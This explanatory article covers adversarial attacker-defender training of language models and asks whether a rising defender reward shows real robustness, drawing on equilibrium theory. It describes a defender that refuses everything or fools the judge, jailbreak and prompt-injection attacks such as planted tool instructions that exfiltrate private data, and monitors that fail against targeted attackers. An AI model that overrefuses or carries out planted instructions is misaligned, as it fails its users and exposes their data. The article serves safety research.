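# Does a rising defender reward in attacker-defender training show real defensive skill?

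## How attackers and defenders are trained together

Attacker-defender training is a method for making a language model harder to misuse. Developers train one model, the attacker, to make another model, the defender, break its rules. They train the defender to resist these attacks while still doing its ordinary job. A judge, which can be a classifier, another language model or a short program, decides whether each attack succeeded. Older safety training uses a fixed collection of attacks. In attacker-defender training, both models train in the same run against the current version of each other, so the attacks change as the defender changes.

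The attacker and defender are both trained by reinforcement learning. Each model produces text and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward text more likely. A policy is the rule that turns an input into probabilities over possible outputs. For a language model, the policy is the model with its current weights. Co-training changes two policies at once, and each policy's reward depends on the other policy.

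### One round

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Self-RedTeam. Each round begins with a seed, a short request from a dataset. Half of the 26,000 seeds ask for something harmful, such as a program that deletes government files. The other half only resemble harmful requests, for instance by asking for a program that reads public government files. The attacker rewrites the seed to make a harmful request look more innocent, or to make a harmless one look suspicious without changing what it asks for. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it. Both models reason before they write, and neither sees the other's reasoning.

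The judge, a classifier named WildGuard, then labels whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains a set amount for a harmless answer and loses it for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for correctly choosing whether to refuse, and loses that amount for choosing wrongly. If both amounts are 1, refusing a harmful request scores +2 and fulfilling it scores −2, while properly answering a harmless request scores +2 and refusing it scores 0. The attacker receives the defender's score with the sign reversed, plus small rewards for keeping the seed's purpose and for correct formatting. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. Finally, the algorithm updates the weights, so the next round starts with slightly different models.

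When the attacker's and defender's rewards are exact opposites, the game is zero-sum, which suits the theory of equilibrium, a state in which neither side could gain by changing its policy alone. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, think this makes the attacker's task too easy, because an attacker could win just by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. In their own system, AdvGame, the attacker scores on a harmful seed when the defender complies, and on a harmless seed when the defender refuses. Their judge picks the better of two answers instead of labelling them as WildGuard does, because language models are more reliable at comparing two texts than at scoring one.

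### The two usual tasks

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both train on jailbreaking, in which the user is the adversary and tries to elicit harmful answers. The defender fails if it gives help that its rules forbid.

The other task is indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an agent reads. An agent is a model that does a job by calling tools, such as those for reading e-mail, searching the web or editing files. The user is honest, and the attacker controls only part of what the agent reads, where it might plant an instruction to send private data to an outside address. The defender fails if it carries out the instruction.

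*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes OpenAI's attacker model of the same name, uses both tasks. For planted instructions, the training loop draws an agent's job, a defender, a place for the attack (typically the result of one tool call) and a goal for the attacker. The attacker may test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version, and the loop discards the drafts. Automatic checks give a reward of 0 to any attack that alters more than a real adversary could. If the attack is valid, the loop inserts it and lets the defender continue from that point. It then rewards the attacker for reaching its goal and the defender for ignoring the instruction and finishing the job. For jailbreaks, the judge uses a rubric to score how close the answer comes to a maximally harmful one. The attacker learns to raise that score and the defender to lower it.

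An agent can complete the user's purchase and still leak the user's one-time password, so the reward for this task has to distinguish safety from usefulness. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this with three values. The defender gets +1 if it completes the task safely, −0.2 if it stays safe but does not finish, and −1 if the attack succeeds, whether or not it finishes. The attacker gets 1 for a successful attack and 0.05 for a well-formed attack that fails. Programs check whether the task was completed and whether the attack succeeded, using the record of the run or the final state of the tools. A defender whose reward on a task rises from −0.2 to +1 has therefore become more useful but no safer.

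*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) combines the two tasks in one run with six categories of attack, including planted instructions, misinformation and jailbreaks in the user's own request. The attacker writes the whole scenario, including the request, the tool descriptions and what the agent will observe. Its reward is the negative of the defender's average reward, which combines safety and usefulness. The objection about gibberish seems to apply here too, since an attacker with this reward can also gain by writing jobs that no agent could finish.

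### Weights and the order of updates

One model can play both attacker and defender. In Self-RedTeam, the two roles share all their weights and differ only in their instructions. Many people mean this arrangement when they say "self-play", though the term also covers two separate models that learn by playing against each other. Liu and colleagues needed no more GPU memory for this shared training than for training a defender alone on fixed attacks, but it took 44 to 48% more time because the model had to write the attacks during training.

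Paulus and colleagues argue that the attacker and defender should have separate weights. If they share weights, what the model learns as attacker affects its behaviour as defender, and the attacker may start refusing to write attacks at all. They also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks under the right prompt is unsafe to deploy as a defender. Their experience with Llama 3.1 gives some support to the concern about refusal. The safety-trained version would not write attacks, so they used a copy without the refusal behaviour as the attacker.

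*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two systems on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The untrained 7-billion-parameter defender gave harmful answers to 18.8% of them, the Self-RedTeam version to 16.8% and the AdvGame version to 4.7%. The systems also differ in their rewards, judges and learning rules, so the large gap between them can't be attributed to the weights alone.

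Designers also have to decide when to update each model. AdvGame updates both after every batch. *MAGIC* (2026) alternates, freezing the attacker while the defender learns to answer its attacks and then training the attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues switch between the two models every ten steps. When they switched at every step, the rate of harmful answers rose from 4.9% to 6.0% on HarmBench and from 22.9% to 28.2% on a set of older jailbreaks. Both differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so the exact interval probably matters little at this scale. Paulus and colleagues criticize alternation with much longer phases, in which developers finish training an attacker, then train a defender on its output, and begin again.

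### From reward to update

A raw reward is hard to learn from by itself. An attack that earns 0.4 is a good one against a strong defender and a poor one against a weak defender. Learning rules therefore convert the reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better an output did than one would have expected. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper, the expectation comes from the model's other attempts. The model produces a group of outputs for the same prompt, and each output receives

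A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is its own reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks for one request and 4 of them succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. These figures use the population formula for the standard deviation, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do. The sample formula, which divides by 15 instead of 16, would give +1.68 and −0.56. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.

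More generally, if a share p of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A single success among 16 gets +3.87, so training very strongly reinforces a rare attack that works.

If all 16 attacks fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula is undefined. Bullwinkel and colleagues then set the advantage to zero, so the attacker learns nothing from the request. A defender that blocks everything therefore also stops the attacker from improving, at least when only success earns a reward.

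When Bullwinkel and colleagues started both models from scratch, the defender came to dominate, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. To prevent this, they train the attacker alone first and use graded scores between 0 and 1, including one for the quality of the attack, so that fewer groups end in a tie. Without this earlier attacker training, the defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, although the three runs behind the higher figure varied widely. Zhang and colleagues similarly begin by training their attacker on successful attacks by stronger models.

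GRPO is one of several learning rules in use. Liu and colleagues standardise rewards across a whole batch, separately for each role. Zhang and colleagues train an extra network for each side to predict the reward, and AdvGame needs only the winner and loser of each comparison. The figure of +1.73 is specific to GRPO, but all of these rules depend on some outputs doing better than others.

### Attack success rate

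Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks or harmful requests for which the judge decides that the defender failed. This rate depends on whether it is calculated per test case or per attempt. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count a test case as broken if at least one attempt succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's announcement of the same work, averages the success rate over all attempts. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the average is 5%, but the chance of at least one success is about 40%.

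The rate also depends on the attacker as much as on the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a range of attackers against one unchanged defender, GPT-4.1, using the same requests and the same judge. In multi-turn conversations, a version of GPT-4o that no longer refused requests after fine-tuning succeeded on 11.5% of the requests, while a 14-billion-parameter model they trained specifically to attack succeeded on 91.0%.

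### Where the practice came from

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) made the idea of training two networks against each other widely known. One network produces artificial data, such as images, and the other estimates whether a sample is real or artificial. The paper compares the pair to counterfeiters and police, and its algorithm updates the two in alternation.

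In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train only the attacker and left the defending chatbot unchanged. The attacker wrote questions for the chatbot, which had 280 billion parameters, and was rewarded when a classifier judged the replies offensive. Its questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time before this training, and the most aggressive trained version drew them over 40% of the time. The researchers also suggest training both models jointly, as in generative adversarial networks.

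By July 2026 OpenAI was training attackers and defenders together at the scale of a large post-training run. Post-training is the stage in which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text. Wallace and colleagues report that training GPT-Red, the attacker, took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for recent production models in the GPT-5 series. GPT-Red faced a population of defenders, which kept it from settling on one kind of attack. GPT-5.6, the model OpenAI set out to protect, was not one of them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks after GPT-Red was finished, so its robustness comes from a later step than the co-training.

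### The question

S(D, A) is the average reward of defender D against attacker A. A co-training run that uses only the current attacker records S(Dₜ, Aₜ), the defender's average reward at step t against the attacker at that step. Both the defender and the attacker change along the curve. Developers use curves of this kind to make decisions. Zhang and colleagues, who also mixed in older attackers, chose their co-trained defender from the checkpoint (saved copy) at step 430, where the defender's training reward was highest.

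Anyone who deploys the defender needs a different comparison, one that shows whether training improved it against attackers it did not train with. The defender's opponent pool is the set of attacks it met in training, with their frequencies. Let B be an attacker whose attacks come from outside that pool, D₀ the defender before training, and D₁ the defender after it. The defender has improved against B if S(D₁, B) is higher than S(D₀, B).

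## Why a rising defender reward is ambiguous

The training reward S(Dₜ, Aₜ) is an average over the attacks that the current attacker writes. In Paulus and colleagues' formulation, the defender maximises its expected reward over requests drawn from the current attacker, minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the same kind of average, as do Liu and colleagues. This average can rise because the defender scores better on the same attacks or because the mix of attacks changes, and the reward curve doesn't show which happened.

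In Bullwinkel and colleagues' co-training, the defender's safety reward rose and levelled off after about 500 steps, while the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of framings. On HarmBench, training cut the defender's rate of harmful answers by three-quarters, to 4.7%. On DAN, the set of older jailbreaks, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. The defender clearly learned something, but it improved much less on jailbreaks unlike its attacker's. The researchers suggest that the attacker's narrow range of framings may be the reason.

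### Splitting the change in two

Suppose one sorts the attacks into families, meaning broad kinds such as role play or requests reframed as fiction. Let wₖ be the share of family k in the opponent pool and bₖ the share of its attacks that the defender blocks. If a blocked attack earns the defender 1 and a successful one earns it 0, and one leaves harmless requests aside, the defender's reward is

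S(D, A) = Σₖ wₖ bₖ

The shares depend on the attacker and the block rates mostly on the defender. Write D₀ and A₀ for the two models early in training, and D₁ and A₁ for the same models later. The change in reward is then

S(D₁, A₁) − S(D₀, A₀) = [S(D₁, A₀) − S(D₀, A₀)] + [S(D₁, A₁) − S(D₁, A₀)]

The first bracket, the defender term, compares the two defenders on the same early pool. The second bracket, the pool term, compares the two pools against the same late defender.

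Demographers have the same problem with death rates. A country's crude death rate, or deaths per person, can fall because people of each age die less often or because the population has become younger. In *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, Vaupel and Canudas-Romo prove a formula that separates a change in a population average into these two parts, and apply it to death rates in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. In co-training, the block rate for each family corresponds to the death rate at each age, and the opponent pool to the age structure.

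### An example with three attack families

Early in this invented run, the attacker uses three attack families equally often, and the defender blocks 40% of the attacks from each. Later, the attacker uses only family 1.

| Attack family | Early share of pool | Late share of pool | Early block rate | Late block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 40% | 90% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 40% | 30% |

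The reward rises by 0.50, from 0.40 early to 0.90 late. On the early pool, the late defender would score (0.90 + 0.40 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.533. The defender term is 0.533 − 0.40 = 0.133, and the pool term is 0.90 − 0.533 = 0.367. Nearly three-quarters of the rise occurs because the attacker dropped the two families that the defender handles badly.

The defender has also become worse in one respect, because its lowest block rate has fallen from 40% to 30%. An adversary who knew this would send only family 3 and succeed 70% of the time, compared with 60% before training. Exploitability measures this kind of weakness by comparing a defender's result against its best-responding attacker with the value at equilibrium.

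### Why the order matters

Changing the pool first is equally valid. The early defender blocks 40% of every family, so its reward stays at 0.40 against the late pool, and the pool term is 0. Replacing the early defender with the late one then raises the reward from 0.40 to 0.90, so the defender term is 0.50. With the same data, this order attributes the entire increase to the defender.

The two answers differ because the shares and the block rates both changed, and part of the rise needs both changes. Its size is the sum, over the families, of the change in share times the change in block rate:

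(2/3 × 0.50) + (−1/3 × 0) + (−1/3 × −0.10) = 0.367

This overlap is counted in the term for whichever is changed second, the defender or the pool. The overlap is large here because the attacker moved towards the one family on which the defender improved. That can easily happen in co-training, since the defender learns from whatever the attacker sends.

There are ways to avoid choosing an order. The U.S. Census Bureau's manual *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* divides the difference between two rates into separate effects with no interaction term, which makes the results easier to interpret. Averaging the two orders does this for the example and gives 0.317 to the defender and 0.183 to the pool. The defender's share comes from comparing the two defenders on a pool halfway between the early and late ones, with two-thirds of the attacks from family 1 and a sixth from each of the others.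 But that pool still depends on the attacker's final mix of attacks, so two identical defenders could get different scores because their attackers had settled on different families.

One can also split the change at every training step and add up the pieces. Vaupel and Canudas-Romo apply their formula to rates of change at an instant, where the overlap disappears. Over a whole run, though, the sums depend on the path training took. If the attacker moved to family 1 first and the defender then adapted, the sums are 0 for the pool and 0.50 for the defender. If the defender changed first, they are 0.367 for the pool and 0.133 for the defender. The attacker probably moved first in a run like this one, because that would explain why the defender improved only on family 1. In that case, an accurate step-by-step split would attribute the entire rise to the defender, although training left it weaker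 on family 3.

### A fixed reference pool

The way out is to compare all defenders on one pool that does not depend on the run. If the reference pool contains family 1 with share q₁ and family 3 with share q₃, the late defender's gain on it is

0.50 q₁ − 0.10 q₃

Family 2 contributes nothing to the gain because its block rate did not change. The gain is 0.133 on an equal mix, 0.50 if the pool holds only family 1, and −0.10 if it holds only family 3. The late defender is better on any mix in which family 3 is less than five times as common as family 1. The result still depends on the mix, and people who expect different adversaries may choose different mixes, but it no longer depends on the attacker's behaviour during training.

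The reference pool should consist of saved attacks, because fixing only each family's share would miss changes within the families. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes a co-training run in which the mix of families became more even, with the sum of the squared shares, an index of concentration, falling from 0.400 to 0.277. Yet attacks from the same family on the same harmful request became more alike. The average distance between them fell from 0.208 to 0.130, measured with an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Someone looking only at the shares would have concluded that the pool had become more varied.

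The saved attacks must also stay out of the defender's training. Liu and colleagues trained one 14-billion-parameter defender on a fixed collection of attacks and another by self-play. Because the fixed collection doesn't change, any rise in reward on it comes from changes in the defender. In training, that defender quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness and also won more often than the self-play defender on when to refuse. Despite these better training results, 51.4% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it, compared with 27.2% for the self-play defender and 74.2% for the untrained model. Both trained defenders answered about 97% of the harmless requests in a separate test, so a difference in how readily they answer does not explain the gap.

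### Why the attacker does not go back

The attacker in the example learns only about attacks that it writes, so it keeps using family 1, where it now succeeds 10% of the time, even though family 3 would succeed 70% of the time.

One can see this in a simple model where the attacker picks family k with probability πₖ and training adjusts a score θₖ for each family, with πₖ proportional to e^θₖ. Let fₖ be the success rate of family k and J the attacker's average success rate. The expected push on the score of family k is

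∂J/∂θₖ = πₖ (fₖ − J)

The bracket measures how much better family k is than the attacker's average. The factor πₖ multiplies this advantage by the family's share of attacks, so training pushes the attacker only weakly towards a rare family and not at all towards one it never uses. If all three families were equally common, the push towards family 3 against the late defender would be 1/3 × (0.70 − 0.467) = 0.078. If family 3 has fallen to one attack in a million and nearly all the rest are from family 1, the push is about 0.0000006, more than a hundred thousand times weaker.

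Group-relative training strongly reinforces a rare success, but only after the attacker has written a successful attack. Tava's attacker writes 1,536 attacks per update. If one in a million were a family 3 attack, one would appear about every 650 updates, and Tava's runs last 24 updates.

Other parts of training do little to bring the family back. When a family 1 attack fails, training makes it less likely, but in the simple model the other families gain the lost probability in proportion to what they already have, so the missing family gains little. The attacker learns nothing from a group in which all 16 attacks fail, which happens in about 19% of groups when the defender blocks 90% of attacks and about 85% when it blocks 99%. Tava's algorithm also penalises the attacker for drifting from its original model, with a small weight of 0.005. It estimates this penalty on attacks already written,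 so the pull towards a missing family is probably weak.

The example doesn't yet explain why the attacker would prefer family 1 at the start, when all three families worked equally well. Tava's experiments suggest that a small early lead can be enough. The attacker's reward there depends only on success, not on variety. Over the first half of training, attacks were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if their closest match in the previous round had succeeded. An attacker rewarded only for success will therefore tend to stay close to attacks that worked before, and Tava's did so even against a defender that never changed.

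A language model's probabilities are never exactly zero, and training on one attack family can change how often it writes another, so an abandoned family might come back by accident. The simple model shows only that a high success rate on an abandoned family does not by itself bring the attacker back to it.

### When narrowing lowers the reward

The pool term can also be negative. If the attacker in the example had settled on family 3, the late defender's reward would have been 0.30, below its starting value.

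*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports three co-training runs in which the attacks became less varied. The attacker had 14 billion parameters, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. By the end, the average distance between attacks on the same request was 61 to 63% of what it had been before training. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Over the same period, the median success rate of the attacks rose from 4.2% to 40.1%. Since the defender's results got worse while the attacks became less varied, a falling defender reward is no evidence that the attacks are still varied.

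Tava also tested every version of the attacker against a frozen copy of the original defender, so any change in the results had to come from the attacker. On the first attempt at each of 26 harmful requests, the untrained attackers succeeded on at most 4%, and the final attackers succeeded on 58 to 81%. The attackers had clearly kept learning, so their rising success in training was not due only to the defender getting weaker.

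### The Red Queen

When two populations evolve against each other in a computer simulation, a score against current opponents can stay flat while both sides improve, because each side's progress cancels the other's. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller pointed this out in 1995, borrowing the name "Red Queen" from biologists, who use it for species that keep adapting to each other without either gaining an advantage. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place.

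The following block rates, again invented, show how.

| | Early attacker | Late attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Early defender | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Late defender | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The training curve records only the early defender against the early attacker and the late defender against the late attacker, and both score 0.50. Replacing the early defender with the late one raises the reward by 0.40 against either attacker (the defender term, +0.40), while replacing the early attacker with the late one lowers it by 0.40 against either defender (the pool term, −0.40). The curve would have the same endpoints if all four entries were 0.50, but then neither side would have made any progress. A flat curve could also come from cycling, in which both sides keep dropping and rediscovering the same strategies.

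Tava's second study gives enough numbers for a rough split of this kind in a real run. The original defender blocked 96% of the untrained attacker's attempts but only 16% of those by the attacker at the end of co-training. The co-trained defender blocked 35 to 43% of attacks near the end. Its block rate had fallen by more than half since the start, but it seems to have done about 20 to 25 points better against the late attacker than the original defender would have. The comparison is imprecise because the two defenders' results against the late attacker come from different sets of harmful requests, and there was only one run. Still, the defender probably did learn, even though its reward fell.

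Wallace and colleagues found a similar pattern in a controlled self-play experiment. The attacker's success rate against one defender dipped when the defender learned to stop a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Meanwhile, the defender's robustness to instructions planted in chat messages, measured on held-out tests, rose fairly steadily. Later versions of the attacker were also better at breaking nearly all versions of the defender. Both sides were improving while the training score rose and fell, so the held-out tests are much better evidence of the defender's progress than the training score is.

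Keeping old opponents in the pool makes the score somewhat easier to interpret. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), language models write programs that fight for control of a simulated computer's memory in a game called Core War. Each new program competes against a growing pool of earlier ones, which favours strategies that work against many opponents. A program's score can't rise just because an old threat has disappeared. But because the pool grows each round, scores from different rounds are not directly comparable.

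### Five causes of a rising reward

Splitting the reward separates the effect of a narrower pool of attacks from all other causes of the rise. Those other causes all end up in the defender term, including some that have little to do with skill. For example, a defender's block rate rises on every attack family if it refuses every request, or if it learns to write harmful answers that the judge mistakes for safe ones.

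An attacker that has stopped learning is harder to identify. When this happens, the pool stays roughly the same and the defender gradually learns to block it, much as Liu and colleagues' defender did with its fixed collection. One sign of whether an attacker can still learn is the share of groups that contain both successes and failures. In Tava's first study this share rose from 39% to 89%, so those attackers had plenty to learn from. A low share is harder to interpret, because it could also mean that the defender has become very good. Testing successive attackers against a frozen defender helps distinguish the two cases, provided the defender is neither so weak nor so strong that every attacker gets the same score.

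Several of these causes can operate in the same run, so finding one does not rule out the others.

| Cause | How it raises the reward | Measurement that tells it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The defender blocks more attacks of many kinds | The block rate also rises on held-out attacks, while the defender still answers harmless requests |
| Narrowed pool | The attacker drops families that the defender handles badly | The reward rises much less on a fixed reference pool than on the current one, and the saved attacks become less varied |
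| Attacker that has stopped learning | The defender catches up with attacks that no longer improve | Later attackers do no better than earlier ones against the same frozen defender |
| Blanket refusal | The defender refuses harmful and harmless requests alike | The refusal rate also rises on harmless requests |
| Judge error | The judge labels failed defences as successes | A different judge or human readers find more failures in the same answers |

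## What a game-theoretic equilibrium would guarantee

A defender's training reward depends on the attacker it trained against. Game theory sets a stricter standard: how well the defender does against the worst possible attacker. Liu and colleagues use this standard to argue that co-training leads towards a defender that answers every prompt safely.

### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

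In a zero-sum game, a defender that earns S(D, A) leaves the attacker with −S(D, A). The attacker's best response to D is the attacker that makes S(D, A) smallest, and the defender's best response to A is the defender that makes it largest. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (D\*, A\*) in which each is a best response to the other. For every other defender D and attacker A,

S(D, A\*) ≤ S(D\*, A\*) ≤ S(D\*, A)

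The left half means that no other defender would earn a higher reward against A\*, and the right half means that no other attacker would reduce D\*'s reward. The reward in the middle is the value of the game, v. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but they all have the same value. At least one equilibrium exists if each side has finitely many moves and can choose among them at random. The number of moves is finite if prompts and answers have limited length, but a network with a fixed number of weights may not be able to represent the random mixture that an equilibrium needs.

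Exploitability measures how far a defender falls short of this standard. Using the definition in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023), a defender's exploitability is

e(D) = v − min S(D, A)

where the minimum is over all attackers. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, a player who picks each move a third of the time averages 0 against anyone. This is the equilibrium, and v is 0. A player who always picks rock loses every round to paper and has an exploitability of 1. For language models nobody can calculate the figure exactly, since finding a true best response is intractable in large games, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) notes.

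### Theorem 1 and its proof

Liu and colleagues prove their theorem for a simplified version of their game. In it, the judge assigns a reward between −1 and 1 to the defender's answer to a prompt y. A harmful answer gets −1, and a safe answer gets 0 or more, depending on its quality. A refusal always gets exactly 0, because it is safe but unhelpful.

According to Theorem 1, if the two policies are at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to any prompt has a reward of at least 0, so the judge considers it safe. Liu and colleagues argue by contradiction, but the same proof also runs forwards:

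1. A defender that refuses everything would earn 0 against A\*. Since D\* is a best response to A\*, it earns at least as much, so v ≥ 0.
2. Take any prompt y. The attacker could switch to sending y every time. At equilibrium no switch lowers the defender's reward, so S(D\*, y) ≥ v.
3. Together these give S(D\*, y) ≥ 0. A harmful answer would have scored −1, so the answer to y is safe.

The result covers even prompts that the attacker never sends at equilibrium, because it requires only that the attacker could send them. It relies on the judge's verdicts, so a harmful answer that the judge mistakes for safe would still satisfy the theorem.

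Language models usually pick their answers partly at random, which weakens step 3. S(D\*, y) is then an average over possible answers, and *MAGIC* points out that a non-negative average still allows some harmful ones. Suppose v is 0, a good, safe answer to y scores 1, and a harmful one scores −1. A defender that gives each half the time averages 0 on y, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to y. If A\* never sends y, the defender has no reason to improve its answers to y either.

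*MAGIC* therefore uses a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. An optimal defender gives only answers with the highest available reward. It can always refuse, which scores at least 0, so every answer it gives is safe. This stronger guarantee comes mostly from the definition, which already requires the best behaviour on every prompt. *MAGIC* acknowledges that computing this equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models. Its alternating training only approximates one, and the defender still practises only on prompts that the current attacker writes.

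### If the attacker can reach only some prompts

Step 2 requires an attacker that can switch to any prompt. Suppose it can send only prompts from a set R. Step 1 still holds, and step 2 holds for each prompt in R, so D\* answers every prompt in R safely. But the defender's answers to prompts outside R never affect its reward, so a defender can be at equilibrium even if it answers all of those prompts harmfully.

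In Self-RedTeam, the attacker writes a single message that must keep to the purpose of its seed, so R excludes multi-turn conversations and instructions planted in an agent's tools. Once a run has settled on a few families of attacks, R is in effect those families. The attacker could in principle still write any single message of the right length, but training hardly pushes it towards families it has abandoned.

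In an appendix, Liu and colleagues write that the theorem describes a property of an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training reaches one. They also claim safety only against attackers that follow the required format and remain able to write harmless prompts. Jaques, a co-author, is more hopeful in the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, and expects the defender's constant patching to force the attacker to find more diverse attacks and "eventually cover the entire space of attacks". If that happened, R would grow to include every prompt, but the proof does not imply that it will.

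### Close to an equilibrium

Real training can at best come close to an equilibrium. If the attacker can send any prompt, being close still gives some protection, because a defender with exploitability e earns at least v − e on every prompt. If no safe answer to a plainly harmful request scores above 0, the attacker could send that request every time, so v can't be above 0, and by step 1 it is exactly 0. The defender's chance of giving a harmful answer to this request is then at most e. An exploitability of 0.05 would mean a failure rate of at most 5% on the worst such request.

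This protection can disappear if the attacker can move only a small share η of its prompts to y. Suppose that no permitted move would gain it more than g. Then

(1 − η) S(D, A) + η S(D, y) ≥ S(D, A) − g

which simplifies to S(D, y) ≥ S(D, A) − g/η. If the attacker can move 1% of its prompts and would gain at most 0.01 by doing so, the defender's reward on y could be a full point below its average. With an average of 0, it could give a harmful answer to y every time.

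Good average results are even weaker evidence about the worst case. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reflections and Fragments* that a safety monitor can have an arbitrarily small average error and still fail every time against an attacker who looks for its weakness. In their construction, two messages are harmless separately but harmful together. The monitor labels everything safe and is nearly always right only because the pair is rare in the test data.

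### Why a flat reward curve does not show an equilibrium

When a reward curve levels off, the score has stopped changing much. An equilibrium also requires that neither side could improve its result by any change to its strategy, however large.

The invented defender that blocked 90% of family 1 attacks but only 30% of family 3 attacks would keep a reward of 0.90 against an attacker stuck on family 1, but a best-responding attacker would use family 3 and hold it to 0.30. If some defender could block everything, v would be 1 and this defender's exploitability would be 0.70. The attacker stuck on family 1 is in something like a local optimum, where the small changes that training tries bring no noticeable gain, although a large change would.

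An attacker may also be too weak to find the better attack. The attackers that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested on GPT-4.1 differed widely in strength, and a curve that levelled off against a weak attacker would be little evidence of how the defender would do against a strong one.

The two sides can also cycle through the same strategies. This would happen if they played rock-paper-scissors and took turns training, each until it found its best response to the other.

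| Side just trained | Defender plays | Attacker plays | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Rock | Paper | −1 |
| Defender | Scissors | Paper | +1 |
| Attacker | Scissors | Rock | −1 |
| Defender | Paper | Rock | +1 |
| Attacker | Paper | Scissors | −1 |
| Defender | Rock | Scissors | +1 |

After these six phases the cycle starts again. A developer who records the reward at the end of each defender phase sees a flat line at +1, the highest possible score, while one who averages over all phases sees a flat line at 0, the value of the game. Yet the defender's exploitability is 1 throughout. Language models learn in smaller steps, so their cycles would be less regular, but cycling is a common problem. *ApproxED* (2023), which includes rock-paper-scissors among its test games, reports that earlier methods for finding equilibria usually cycle or diverge.

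Mixing old policies can make a defender harder to exploit. The defender in the table plays rock, paper and scissors equally often over a full cycle, so choosing at random among its three versions would be the equilibrium strategy. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) applies this idea to language models by keeping a population of attackers and defenders and looking for the combination that is hardest to exploit. The protection comes from the mixture, so a developer who deploys only the latest or highest-scoring checkpoint doesn't get it.

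In Liu and colleagues' training, the defender's rate of harmless answers settles near 100%, which they take as a sign that training is moving towards the safe region that the theorem predicts. They also tested the defenders with PAIR, a method in which another model keeps revising a prompt after seeing the replies. PAIR succeeded 10.8% of the time against their 14-billion-parameter defender, down from 21.8% before training. The defender had clearly improved, but it was probably still some way from an equilibrium with an unrestricted attacker, because Theorem 1 would cover all of PAIR's attacks, which are single prompts. A different classifier judged this test, which could account for some of the defender's failures.

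### The defender that always refuses

Even at a true equilibrium, the model might be useless. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), a critique of Self-RedTeam, shows that the theorem's game can have equilibria in which the defender refuses every request.

A defender that always refuses earns 0 against every attacker, so the attacker can't gain by changing strategy. The defender can't gain either if the attacker leaves no way to earn more than 0. La Malfa and colleagues start from a reference attacker that concentrates on prompts for which no safe answer scores above 0, and consider only attackers close to it. They prove that if two attackers are within a distance δ of each other, meaning roughly that they differ in a share δ of their prompts, any defender's reward changes by at most 2δ. This bound alone shows only that refusing is within 2δ of the best possible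 reward. To prove that refusing is exactly optimal, they add the condition that the nearby attacker also gives no defender a positive expected reward.

The condition is plausible, since in this game the attacker does best on prompts where even a perfect defender can earn no reward. La Malfa and colleagues show that an oracle, a defender that gives the best safe answer to every prompt, can be at equilibrium with an attacker that sends only such prompts. The oracle then earns 0, the same as a defender that always refuses, although ordinary users would notice the difference at once. Theorem 1 holds for both defenders because it guarantees safety but not usefulness.

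In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues extend the result to conversations of several turns. Their game counts only malicious interactions, and the defender gets −1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Since 0 is the highest possible reward, always refusing is optimal against every attacker. Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques co-wrote both this paper and the earlier Self-RedTeam paper, so the point no longer seems to be in dispute.

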